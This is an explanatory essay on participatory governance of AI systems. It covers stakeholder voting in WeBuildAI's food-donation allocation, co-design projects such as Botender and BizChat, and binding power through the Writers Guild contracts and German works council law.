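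*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or caterer has surplus food, the charity's dispatchers choose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to pick the ones they had used recently. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but its staff weren't sure how to weigh need against driving distance.

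### From a person's choices to a vote

The researchers built models for 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen of them completed all the individual sessions. The models used eight factors, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. The researchers chose the factors that the charity's stakeholders had mentioned most in earlier interviews and that had reliable data.

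Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients. One might be ten minutes away in a fairly well-off area and the other 40 minutes away in a poor one, and the participant said which should get the food. From these answers the researchers estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. The model gives every recipient a score:

score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + … + (weight 8 × donation type)

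Someone who wants short drives would have a negative weight on travel time. The model allows for some randomness in people's judgements, so the bigger the gap between two recipients' scores, the more likely the person is to pick the higher-scoring one. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but this simple sum predicted people's answers best.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule by deciding how many points a recipient should get for each factor. They then saw their rule and the fitted model without labels, along with the cases on which the two disagreed, and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles,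 and he distrusted his case-by-case answers.

The two methods could also bring out different values in the same person. One of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and favoured short travel times when she compared pairs, but favoured recipients in poor areas when she wrote a rule. Neither answer is obviously her real preference, so the researchers' choice of method can affect what people seem to want.

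On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers from the 14 participants with results. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 56%, little better than chance, to 94%.

### Adding up the rankings

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method in which a first place among *m* organisations earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and a last place 0. The organisation with the most points goes to the top of the list. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

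Suppose that four groups rank three pantries, A, B and C. A first place is worth two points and a second place one.

| Group and its ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients: C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers: A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Donors: B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total if staff count double** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
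| **Total if recipients count double** | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Doubling the staff's weight makes A the winner and doubling the recipients' weight makes C the winner, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide a close vote.

In WeBuildAI, the participants set the weights. The researchers asked them how much voting power each group should have and averaged the answers, which gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave staff the most, because staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last. With these weights, the example above gives A 1.30 points, B 0.92 and C 0.78, so A, the staff's favourite, wins.

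The algorithm splits each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. The staff, who work for the project owner, therefore held nearly half the votes in a system meant to share control, though that may be reasonable given what they know.

The people who eat the food had no vote on donations or on the weights. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how food reaches the pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them as human proxies.

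The list of options also affects the result. Suppose the charity adds a fourth pantry, D, which every group ranks just below A. First place is now worth three points, and with equal weights A scores 8, B and C score 6 each, and D scores 4. Adding a slightly worse version of A has turned a tie into a clear win for A. An organisation that controls the list can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's vote.

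### What happened to the algorithm

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018, comparing its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
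| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without longer drives. But the test somewhat overstates the algorithm's performance, because it treated every organisation that was open and handled that type of food as willing to take the donation, whereas dispatchers had to find one that actually accepted.

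It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random gave a more even distribution than the algorithm did, with an inequality score of 32 compared with 42, so much of the gain in evenness may have come from breaking the dispatchers' habits. The algorithm also favoured poorer areas, which a lottery can't do, but a developer could have written a rule that does. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with such a rule.

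All the participants interviewed said that including several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to view the charity more positively. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. Her reaction may have been the best informed, since it was based on a real disagreement that the models revealed. The models also showed that the staff were wrong to assume that volunteers cared mostly about short drives.

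There is no sign that the voting algorithm ever placed a real donation. Lee and colleagues planned a field trial, but the charity now uses a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero, a software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, introduced it in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool back to a partnership with Lee and another researcher. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. The platform's description doesn't mention stakeholders' votes, and dispatchers still make the decision.

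The tool also leaves out food insecurity data because some areas the platform serves don't measure it consistently. So food access and poverty, the factors the disappointed volunteer cared about most, don't affect the ranking.

Hannah Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports that donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the launch. Some of that increase could have happened anyway, because organisations tend to do better after an unusually bad spell. If the tool caused most of it, a rule without any votes can also spread food more evenly.

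*RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool that has sorted the charity's volunteers' feedback since May 2025, so the charity isn't opposed to AI. But Ridge argues that decisions about food should stay with people who know, for example, that rain has made a shelter unusually full. Whatever the reason for the change, the participants had no power to keep their voting rule in use.

### What if people like none of the options?

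Robertson and Salehi use San Francisco's school system in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) to argue that collecting preferences is a poor way to give people a voice. From 2011, families there ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm that did not use machine learning assigned children to schools, following the rankings as far as the number of places allowed. It gave priority to some children, such as those from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and used a lottery to break ties. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system because it had not produced diverse classrooms or fair access to good schools.

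Robertson and Salehi think such systems assume too much about preferences by treating people as having settled views about the options. Parents in San Francisco had 72 elementary schools to research and often relied on what other parents told them. White, well-off parents said that people like them strongly preferred a few schools with good reputations. Such schools often already had more white, well-off pupils.

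The systems also rely on the assumption that a ranking covers everything a family needs. Some parents couldn't consider a distant school because they had no car and there was no school bus. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities. Parents couldn't ask for that by ranking existing schools.

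Lastly, satisfying everyone's preferences may not be good for the group. Even if every child had got into their first-choice school, San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated.

This last objection is weaker against WeBuildAI, because the charity's participants judged which organisation ought to get the food, while parents ranked schools for their own children. Robertson and Salehi also accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power. But the problem of missing options applies to both cases.

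### Preferences that change

A preference model also assumes that people would give the same answer tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals rarely changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but they did so about 10% to 18% of the time on the questions that divided people, which are the cases where a vote matters most.

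Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less as the time between sessions increased. Models of people with the least stable preferences made more errors than models of those with the most stable, and their errors increased over time. The participants were paid survey takers judging imaginary patients, so people who run food pantries may have steadier views about food. But the study lasted at most two weeks, while a deployed model might vote for years, even on behalf of a volunteer who has left.

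The obvious remedy is to ask people again from time to time, and Lee and colleagues considered letting participants update their models whenever they liked. But most projects ask people for their preferences only once. Asking again also leaves open which answer to follow when the answers differ. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a model should change if someone has thought harder about the question, but not if they were tired. The reason for a change isn't clear from the choices alone. The city could ask people to explain the answers they changed, which would take more of their time but would be better than averaging the old and new answers.

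Like simulated participants, preference models can be accurate overall and still misrepresent a group. A model that gets 90% of all votes right could be wrong about every vote from a group that makes up a tenth of the voters. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) tested methods that fill in missing votes on online platforms, using four consultations with nearly 90,000 participants. Some very accurate methods badly distorted the pattern of agreement or the preferences of particular groups, and none faithfully preserved the overall picture of participants' views. Language models don't solve this problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models trained to predict people's choices between two policies are right about 70% to 77% of the time, and represent some citizens better than others.

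People may also give answers that suit their own interests. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. That seems too optimistic for recipient organisations, since a pantry in a very poor area gains from any rule that gives poverty more weight, whichever donations come in. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that some natural ways of combining preferences can be unstable and encourage strategic behaviour, and that few papers consider people whose values really conflict.

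### Discussion and a right to override

Robertson and Salehi want people to discuss their needs and the system's design, as well as submit preferences. They suggest families could rank the priority rules, such as those favouring siblings or neighbours, or say how much different features of a school matter to them. Discussion would help decide which features go on the list.

A case in San Francisco suggests that better information can change a decision. In 2014 a doctoral student showed district officials simulations of a proposal to rank local children above those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the proposal would make access less fair, and the officials rejected it. Families would need similar tools to take part on equal terms.

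Discussion might also add options to the list, but it would not remove real conflicts, so the city would still need a voting rule and weights.

An override deals with cases the model can't handle. Nearly all of WeBuildAI's participants were glad that a dispatcher made the final choice, because a person may know things that aren't in the data, such as, in one staff member's example, that an organisation loves peaches because it makes peach pies. But the charity controlled this override. The same staff member said she might use the other groups' rankings to break a tie between similar organisations, which would give those groups much less influence than a vote. Participants would have more control if they could see how their own models had voted, correct them, and require an explanation whenever a dispatcher departed from the top of the list.

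### Voting across the whole development process

Most of these problems concern a single voting rule in a single system. In May 2026, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, proposed a general account of what they call collective control of AI. It treats any AI system as a way of combining preferences:

output = *f*(input, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences that *n* stakeholders have stated, and *f* is the system. For WeBuildAI, the input is a new donation, the preferences are the participants' models, and the output is a ranked list. The developer isn't one of the *n* stakeholders, because it decides what *f* is. Many current systems don't use the P terms.

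This lets researchers borrow tests from social choice theory, which judges voting rules by whether they satisfy desirable properties called axioms. One axiom, participation, requires that stating your preferences never gets you a worse result than staying silent. Another, Pareto efficiency, requires that the system never choose an output if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A third test is whether a group that makes up 20% of stakeholders can influence at least 20% of decisions over time. WeBuildAI could well fail this last test, because a group that keeps losing close votes gets nothing to make up for it.

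AI systems are too complex to satisfy such axioms perfectly, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often they break them. To test participation, an auditor would run the system with and without each stakeholder's preferences, and compare the outputs by that person's own standards:

participation score = cases where taking part left the person no worse off ÷ all cases tested

A system that ignores everyone's preferences would score 100%. Its output would be the same whether or not anyone took part, so taking part could never make things worse. Bachmann and colleagues make this point about a different axiom, anonymity, which requires that everyone count equally. An auditor should also count how often the output changes when people's preferences do.

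Bachmann and colleagues also match stages of development to voting methods:

| Decision | What people would vote on | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow the system | The standards it must meet before anyone uses it | Elect a set of measures, then take the median of people's proposed thresholds |
| Training data | The mix of data types, and which types to exclude | Divide the dataset in proportion to people's preferences |
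| Labels | The right label for each example | A vote among annotators, or a label that records their disagreement |
| Model design | Trade-offs such as accuracy against energy use | A vote between workable designs, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
| Values | The principles the system should follow | Elect a set of principles |
| Behaviour in use | Which sources the system may draw on | Divide the sources in proportion to people's preferences |

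The median limits the influence of extreme proposals. Suppose five groups name the highest rate of false alarms they would accept in the city's tool, and their answers are 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 40%. The median is 5% and the average is 12%. If the last group raises its answer to 90% to pull the result upwards, the median stays at 5%, while the average rises to 22%.

The table is useful because it covers the choice of data and model, which few projects have opened to stakeholders. It also covers whether to have an algorithm at all, a decision WeBuildAI's participants never faced. People could vote yes or no before development starts, but Bachmann and colleagues focus on conditional approval, in which the finished system must meet standards that people agreed on beforehand.

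Nobody has yet tested the account on a real system. Bachmann and colleagues present no experiments, and they say that researchers still need to develop benchmarks for counting violations and ways for non-experts to express preferences on technical questions. Measuring control also requires knowing which of two outputs a person would prefer. A preference model would often be used to predict this, so the measure could contain the same errors as the system being evaluated.

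They also don't say who the stakeholders are or how much each should count. They want people to settle those questions democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would still have to choose the council.

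## What changes when stakeholders design alongside developers?

In co-design, the "collaborate" mode of the 2023 grid, stakeholders and developers create and revise proposals together. Stakeholders can therefore add their own options, which people voting on a set list can't do, as parents in San Francisco found when they ranked schools. An applicant who thinks the city should phone everyone in arrears could sketch how that would work, and the developers could build a rough version for her to try.

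Each side first has to learn what the other knows. *Participatory AI* describes a Scandinavian tradition in which designers study how people work now, while the people they study learn what the technology could do. Participants then draw sketches or rearrange a prototype, the developers build something, and everyone tries it and repeats the process.

*Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) shows the usual sequence. The researchers held three group sessions with staff of a homelessness service. They brought themes from earlier interviews and observation, such as "staff have individual biases", and the staff turned their ideas into three sketches. The researchers built a prototype from the sketches, and the staff spent an hour criticising it. The researchers held another session partway through the live deployment, so staff could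 ask for changes after using the tool in their work.

A good process also records what happened to each proposal. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a tool that helps experts write policies for how a language model should behave. Experts tried successive prototypes over three sessions and asked for a way to flag bad responses and a less cluttered sidebar. The researchers documented how they used the feedback in each version, so outsiders can check what came of it.

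Some projects use the word "co-design" even when stakeholders do much less than design alongside developers. For the chatbot in *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026), researchers interviewed two community board members and three residents, built a prototype, and then showed it to 35 older residents in one 90-minute workshop. The residents could influence the next version, but this was closer to a user test than to designing together.

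It also matters who works on which part. In *Building A Civic Tool for Community-Police Engagement to Adapt Neighborhood Policing* (2026), the project team proposed a concept, held a workshop to validate it, and spent four months refining its parts with stakeholders. The police concentrated on the dashboard, while non-profit staff reviewed the survey's wording and ways to reach residents. This division saves everyone time, but it leaves the police with the most say over the dashboard they will use.

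### Why AI is harder to design together

A sketch can show most of what an ordinary online form will do. For the city's benefit tool, it can show a ranked list of applications but not which families will end up at the bottom, because that depends on patterns in past cases. The order may also change when the developers retrain the model. *Participatory AI* therefore argues that nobody can finish designing such a system in advance, and that the people it affects need to keep monitoring and adapting it.

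Anyone can write instructions for a language model in plain English, but people without AI experience tend to adjust the instructions until one example works, without noticing that the change has made other examples worse.

Explaining the technology before asking for ideas helps. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) describes comics that show what a language model can do, what it needs and how it uses feedback. After each stage, participants discussed opportunities, risks and remedies. The researchers supplied a few example risks because people new to design can get frustrated when they start from a blank page.

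Examples can also steer people towards the researchers' own ideas. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, dealt with this by asking 15 educators for their ideas about AI in career guidance before showing them anything. The educators then watched a five-minute video and worked on a digital board where they could rearrange, remove or invent AI functions. By noting when each idea appeared, the researchers could separate what the educators already thought from what the video had suggested.

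The educators wanted control over when the system could draw conclusions about a student, whether it kept those conclusions and who could see them. They had trouble breaking a general chatbot down into separate functions, even with the board. Each session lasted an hour at most and produced a plan, not a working system.

### Six communities and their bots

Showing people a model's replies to specific messages also makes its behaviour easier to discuss. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) did this on Discord, a chat platform where communities run their own spaces, called servers. Many servers use bots to welcome newcomers or enforce rules, but outsiders write most of these bots. Botender lets members design a bot together without writing code.

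A member proposes a task by describing when the bot should act and what it should do. One group wanted its bot to respond to angry messages like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. Botender then generates imaginary messages and shows how the bot would reply. It picks messages that show where the instructions are vague, too narrow or likely to harm the community. If a task bans "inappropriate language", for instance, a test message might contain a word that only some members find offensive.

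Members vote on the replies, save useful cases and edit the instructions. When someone tests an edit, Botender reruns the saved cases to show whether fixing one problem has brought back another. By default, a change needs three votes before anyone can deploy it, and members must judge at least one reply before voting on the change.

Kuo and colleagues first asked 90 people to compare Botender's cases with ordinary test cases. Most thought Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Then 31 members of six servers used the system for five days. The communities included groups of friends, a research lab, a student club and fans of a band. Participants made 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks, and 59% of their edits responded to a specific case.

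The cases influenced what people approved. One group hesitated over a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another group saw from the cases that the replies for a task mentioning religion were appropriate, and accepted the task. The band's group asked for something an outside developer would have been unlikely to suggest: greetings that were "fabulous and gay and fun" but also sad, because the band plays sad country songs.

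Participants could not change what the bot was able to do. It handled one message at a time, so it couldn't follow a conversation, remember birthdays or block a message. One participant expected the bot to learn from votes on its replies, but its behavior changed only when somebody rewrote its instructions. Only a server's administrators could install Botender and let others use it. On the largest server, only six of the 429 members took part in designing the bot.

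The study's requirements and payment inflated these figures somewhat. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. Five days is also too short to show whether a community will maintain its bot. All but one of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. The other had administrative rights and wanted to remove tasks without needing other people's votes.

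The method would suit the city's tool, although a missed eviction is harder to undo than a bad joke on Discord. A panel of applicants and caseworkers could write fictional applications, agree on which ones are urgent, and recheck the model's ranking each time the developers retrain it.

### A business planner in Pittsburgh

*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) followed a tool's use for longer, though its users had less control over it. The tool, BizChat, helps small business owners write the plans that lenders and grant-makers require. The researchers introduced it in four workshops between January and August 2025 with Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh that offers shared equipment and business support. Of BizChat's 48 users, 30 agreed to take part in the study, including 21 from the workshops, and the rest could still use the tool. The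 researchers also interviewed ten people.

Local entrepreneurs had shaped BizChat's design through earlier workshops at another business centre. Some typed with two fingers, so the researchers let users dictate at every step. Others couldn't leave their businesses for training, so the researchers put short lessons inside the tool. Because many owners felt anxious about AI, BizChat starts with what they already know about their business.

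Two BizChat users said a first draft of a business plan now took an hour or less, compared with six months for their previous plans. One of them, a jewellery and clothing designer, got a friend to help with the financial projections and used the plan to win a place at a major fashion event. But on average, users made fewer than one manual edit each after BizChat produced a draft. A business adviser asked whether the tool made things up when an owner's website lacked the facts, and warned that people wouldn't challenge text that sounded convincing. The researchers did not formally assess the plans, so it is unclear how good they were.

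The entrepreneurs' needs led to features in BizChat, but the researchers chose business planning as the task and decided how to meet those needs. Two participants wanted to run their own BizChat workshops. One wanted to hold hers in her garage, and the other thought people in his community would believe him because he was one of them. Both wanted to control how people were introduced to the tool, but they lacked the skills and equipment to run the software themselves.

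The researchers didn't fully control BizChat either. They started with open-source models on a private server, but hosting was expensive and the models improved too quickly for a small team to keep up, so BizChat ran on a company's models. Romero Lauro and colleagues suggest that local organisers could set the opening questions and send requests straight to the people who maintain the tool. This would give communities more say over how they use BizChat, but they would still depend on someone else to keep it running.

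The researchers advertised the workshops as business planning and played down AI to avoid putting people off. The director of a local makerspace objected that this normalised AI and made it harder to refuse. Romero Lauro and colleagues now say that future workshops should make the role of AI clear from the start. That seems right, since people can't make an informed choice about AI if they don't know its role.

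### When nobody uses the design

Stakeholders gain little from influencing a design that is never used. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from non-profits, government agencies and international organisations about 14 projects with outside AI teams, on subjects such as crop prices, refugees and child malnutrition. Only two of the projects had reached deployment when the interviews took place, between August and October 2023.

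The organisations had contributed a great deal. One took about a thousand measurements of grass to train a model that estimates grassland quality. Field staff persuaded mothers who were worried about scams to give their phone numbers to a health information service. When students building a tool to rank environmental complaints reported over 90% accuracy, the official who had asked for it suspected that the model had learned its training examples too closely and would do worse on new complaints.

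Funders often had more say than these partners. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company offering a grant, and the company passed over the one that mattered most to the organisation. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team. The team published a paper about its model, but nobody used the model. Someone working on a humanitarian data platform described a "perverse incentive" to build what the donor wanted, even if nobody in the field wanted it in that form.

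AI teams had their own goals too. University researchers tended to stop once they had a paper, while companies wanted to sell software. A member of an organisation working on Indigenous languages cared about how many people in the community used the model, but the partnership led to publications instead. The same person wondered whether to let the university lead a grant application, because universities usually won the money.

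Many members still valued the work. The official with the complaints tool said the project had helped the agency understand its problem better. Others had learned things they could use in later projects, or had joined mainly to build relationships with researchers. Publicity could help with the next grant application, and one person enjoyed the "wow effect" that an undeployed model had on the organisation's leaders.

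Some of these reasons are better than others. An agency that understands its problem can act on it without AI, and a stronger grant application may pay for something useful. But a presentation that impresses managers doesn't help a farmer or a refugee. Lin and colleagues also found that members lowered their expectations as projects fell short, so their later satisfaction is weak evidence that the projects succeeded.

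The two deployed systems were a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Each organisation started its project and helped choose the problem and the solution. The misinformation project used a simple statistical model because an advanced one would have needed highly trained analysts. The farming organisation insisted on training for its staff and kept the chatbot going after its university partner left.

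Other members wanted similar partnerships, in which researchers ask what an organisation needs before choosing a tool. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee deployment. The study classified seven of the 14 projects as initiated by members on their organisations' behalf. Five of those seven were not deployed, and neither were any of the other seven. Some projects stopped because the funding ran out.

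The sample is small, and some projects were still under way and may have been deployed later. But Lin and colleagues found most of the organisations through public websites and reports, which probably favoured projects with more resources or better results. They also interviewed staff rather than the farmers and refugees the systems were for.

Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) note in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that hospitals and clinics rarely adopt AI systems that support clinical decisions, partly because developers don't involve clinical staff enough. Co-design may therefore make adoption more likely, but Rambach and colleagues found little systematic evidence on how developers apply it.

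Leaving a system unused can also be the right outcome. If applicants help design the benefit tool, decide that it would do harm and persuade the city to drop it, they have influenced the most important decision, which is whether to use the tool at all. Some of the organisations in *Come to us first* could not make that choice because the money or the technical help ended before they could decide.

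### What public agencies left out

The Scandinavian workers who helped create participatory design had more power than these organisations. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites UTOPIA, an early project that produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union. The union didn't depend on the employer, so it could hold the employer to what the workers had designed. Pandey and Saxena argue that North American researchers later turned this political project into a set of design methods.

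Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, had already questioned whether current methods were still true to that tradition. Their paper proposes a one-day workshop for researchers and officials, so it offers examples instead of new data. San Antonio let residents try AI and collected their feedback, and Boston documented how public input changed its project plans.

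Saxena and colleagues say there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Teams make up their own activities, which vary in how deeply they involve people and how much influence they give them, and some amount to "pseudo-participation". Most public agencies buy their AI from private vendors, who may have finished much of the design before residents see it. Saxena and colleagues therefore want to explore contracts that require vendors to hold consultations or co-design sessions.

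Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and a law on police surveillance technology in Oakland. In Allegheny, procurement and design decisions made before any consultation limited what the public could change. Detroit documented a full public process, but it changed nothing. Oakland did better, though campaigners immediately saw the law's exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

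Their explanation is that agencies record what fits their forms, such as attendance figures and comments sorted by theme. An objection to the whole system doesn't fit, so it disappears from the official account. They call this the "legibility trap". This is plausible, but they chose the three cases for their differences and took their coding categories from their own theory, so the study can't show how common the trap is.

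If the city's record of a co-design project lists only the features people requested, it will omit the view of an applicant who wants more caseworkers and no tool. The city should log that proposal too, with its decision and the reasons for it. Pandey and Saxena doubt that better records are enough, because an agency can document an objection carefully and still ignore it.

### New ideas and the last word

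The best argument for co-design is that stakeholders create options nobody else would have proposed. The evidence for this is mixed. A competent designer could have thought of adding dictation to BizChat after watching a few people type, but the band's greetings depended on jokes and tastes that only its community knew. Co-design is most useful for ideas that depend on this kind of knowledge. The city's applicants probably have some, because they know what people do while they wait for a decision.

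None of these studies compared what stakeholders and developers produced together against what equally capable developers produced alone. Keeping a dated copy of the developers' plans from before the first workshop would make this comparison fairly easy.

Critics reply that the developer still controls the code, the budget and the final decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which draws on eight participatory projects, warns that organisations can pick the input they like while keeping control of the agenda and the system. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (2026) asks whether patients and the public can genuinely share power in AI development, and notes that little work has been done to develop AI with them.

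Owning the code seems to matter least. Anyone can copy Botender's code, but a community would still need someone to run it and pay for the model. The participants who wanted to hold BizChat workshops cared more about who introduced the tool than about who owned it. The budget matters more. Some of the projects that Lin and colleagues studied stopped before deployment when the funding ended, so funders can have as much say in the final outcome as developers do.

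The criticism shows that stakeholders' ideas can easily be lost, not that they are worthless. A Discord group could put an idea into use with three votes and little expense, but a tenant's proposal for the benefit tool would need staff, money and approval from people who weren't at the workshop. The city should therefore say before the first session who can reject a proposal and who will pay to run the tool after the project ends. If applicants want more than a promise, they will need an agreement that binds the city.

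## Which arrangements give affected people the power to decide?

An agreement binds the city only if it stops the city from doing something it could previously do alone. If the agency promises to consult a tenants' panel before changing the benefit tool's urgency threshold, it can still make the change over the panel's objections. The panel has binding power if a new threshold has no legal effect until the panel agrees, though only over the threshold.

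Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that this difference matters even when developers mean well. They draw on the concept of domination in political philosophy, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A kind dictator may treat people well, but nothing guarantees that this will last. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that participation lacks "teeth" when developers choose whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop asking, because developers then hold a milder version of the dictator's power.

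Most participatory AI research seems to inform or consult people without sharing control with them or handing it over. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) found this pattern in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, which used Arnstein's ladder to judge how much power recent projects gave participants. They also found that researchers often wrote their papers in ways that made it hard to tell how much power participants had. Asking what the owner can no longer do alone helps clarify vague words such as "partnership".

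Affected people can get binding power over an AI system from a contract, a law, ownership of the system, or control of something its owner needs, such as data. The source matters partly because it determines how they can lose that power. Contracts expire, and legislatures amend laws. A community that owns a model may run out of money to maintain it, and an owner who relies on a community's data may find another supplier.

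### A contract: Hollywood's writers

Film and television writers in the United States bargain with the studios through the Writers Guild of America. Their 2023 strike lasted an entire summer and disrupted production, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The deal that ended it included terms on AI.

The law firm DLA Piper (2023) summarised these as rules for using generative AI in the creative process and a right for the Guild to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that the studios also promised to disclose any use of AI in material they give to writers. A writer hired to fix a weak draft can therefore find out whether AI helped produce it.

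These terms regulate AI without banning it. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer. The right to challenge training is weaker than this disclosure rule, because the Guild can contest a studio's use of old scripts to train AI but the studio doesn't have to ask first.

The writers got these terms because the studios needed new scripts and the writers stopped supplying them. The writers lost months of work, and the studios had to delay productions. Tenants applying for housing benefit couldn't win terms this way, because the city loses nothing if they stop applying.

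The two sides reached the next contract much more easily, agreeing to a four-year deal after roughly three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the deal runs until May 2030, keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds a requirement that studios notify the Guild in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then request a discussion about the licence, including any payment to writers.

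The studio doesn't have to agree to anything in that discussion, so it can still license scripts for this purpose against the Guild's wishes, though no longer in secret. The summary has no new rule for a studio that trains its own model on scripts it already owns, but the Guild keeps its right to challenge training.

AI competed with other priorities in 2026. The Guild describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks, and expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. There is no evidence that the Guild gave up stronger AI terms in return. But a union has to decide where to use its limited leverage, and most members will notice a failing health plan sooner than a training licence.

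The contract also needs enforcement, and arbitrators hear claims under it. The new deal adds five arbitrators to the Los Angeles panel to replace four whom the parties had removed. After the deal, Tom Fontana, president of the eastern union, said in a Writers Guild of America statement that the guilds would turn to enforcing it and monitoring trends in AI. The published summary doesn't show how often studios have disclosed AI use or whether the Guild has ever stopped a model from training on scripts, so the contract's effect on AI systems is unknown.

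### A law: German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. The Works Constitution Act gives the council rights over technology that vary in strength (English translation, Federal Ministry of Justice). *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington, applies these rights to AI.

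| Type of right | Example | Can the employer go ahead if the council objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The employer must tell the council about plans to use AI in work processes | Yes |
| Consultation | The employer must discuss the effects on employees early enough for objections to influence the plans | Yes |
| Co-determination | The employer must reach agreement before using technology that monitors employees | Only if a conciliation committee decides in its favour |

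The right to co-determine monitoring is the most important one for AI. The Act covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", and Covington advises employers to reach agreement on any AI that can monitor employees. Ordinary office software could qualify if it records how many files each person completes.

Other binding rights depend on how the employer uses a system. Using an AI tool to choose which employees to make redundant may require the council's agreement on the selection rules. A general assistant that summarises documents typically wouldn't trigger that right, though the council might still have a say over monitoring or rules for using it.

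The council has less power over whether AI replaces jobs. An employer planning a major reorganisation around AI has to negotiate the plan with the council, but the council can't force it to accept a compromise. The council can still enforce a "social plan", which deals with the consequences for employees.

Suppose a German company handled housing benefit applications for the city. Its works council could hold up the ranking tool if the tool recorded how fast each caseworker worked. The council would have no such right over the threshold for marking a family's file urgent, unless the threshold also affected something on the Act's list, such as the caseworkers' health. The applicants would have no rights under the Act.

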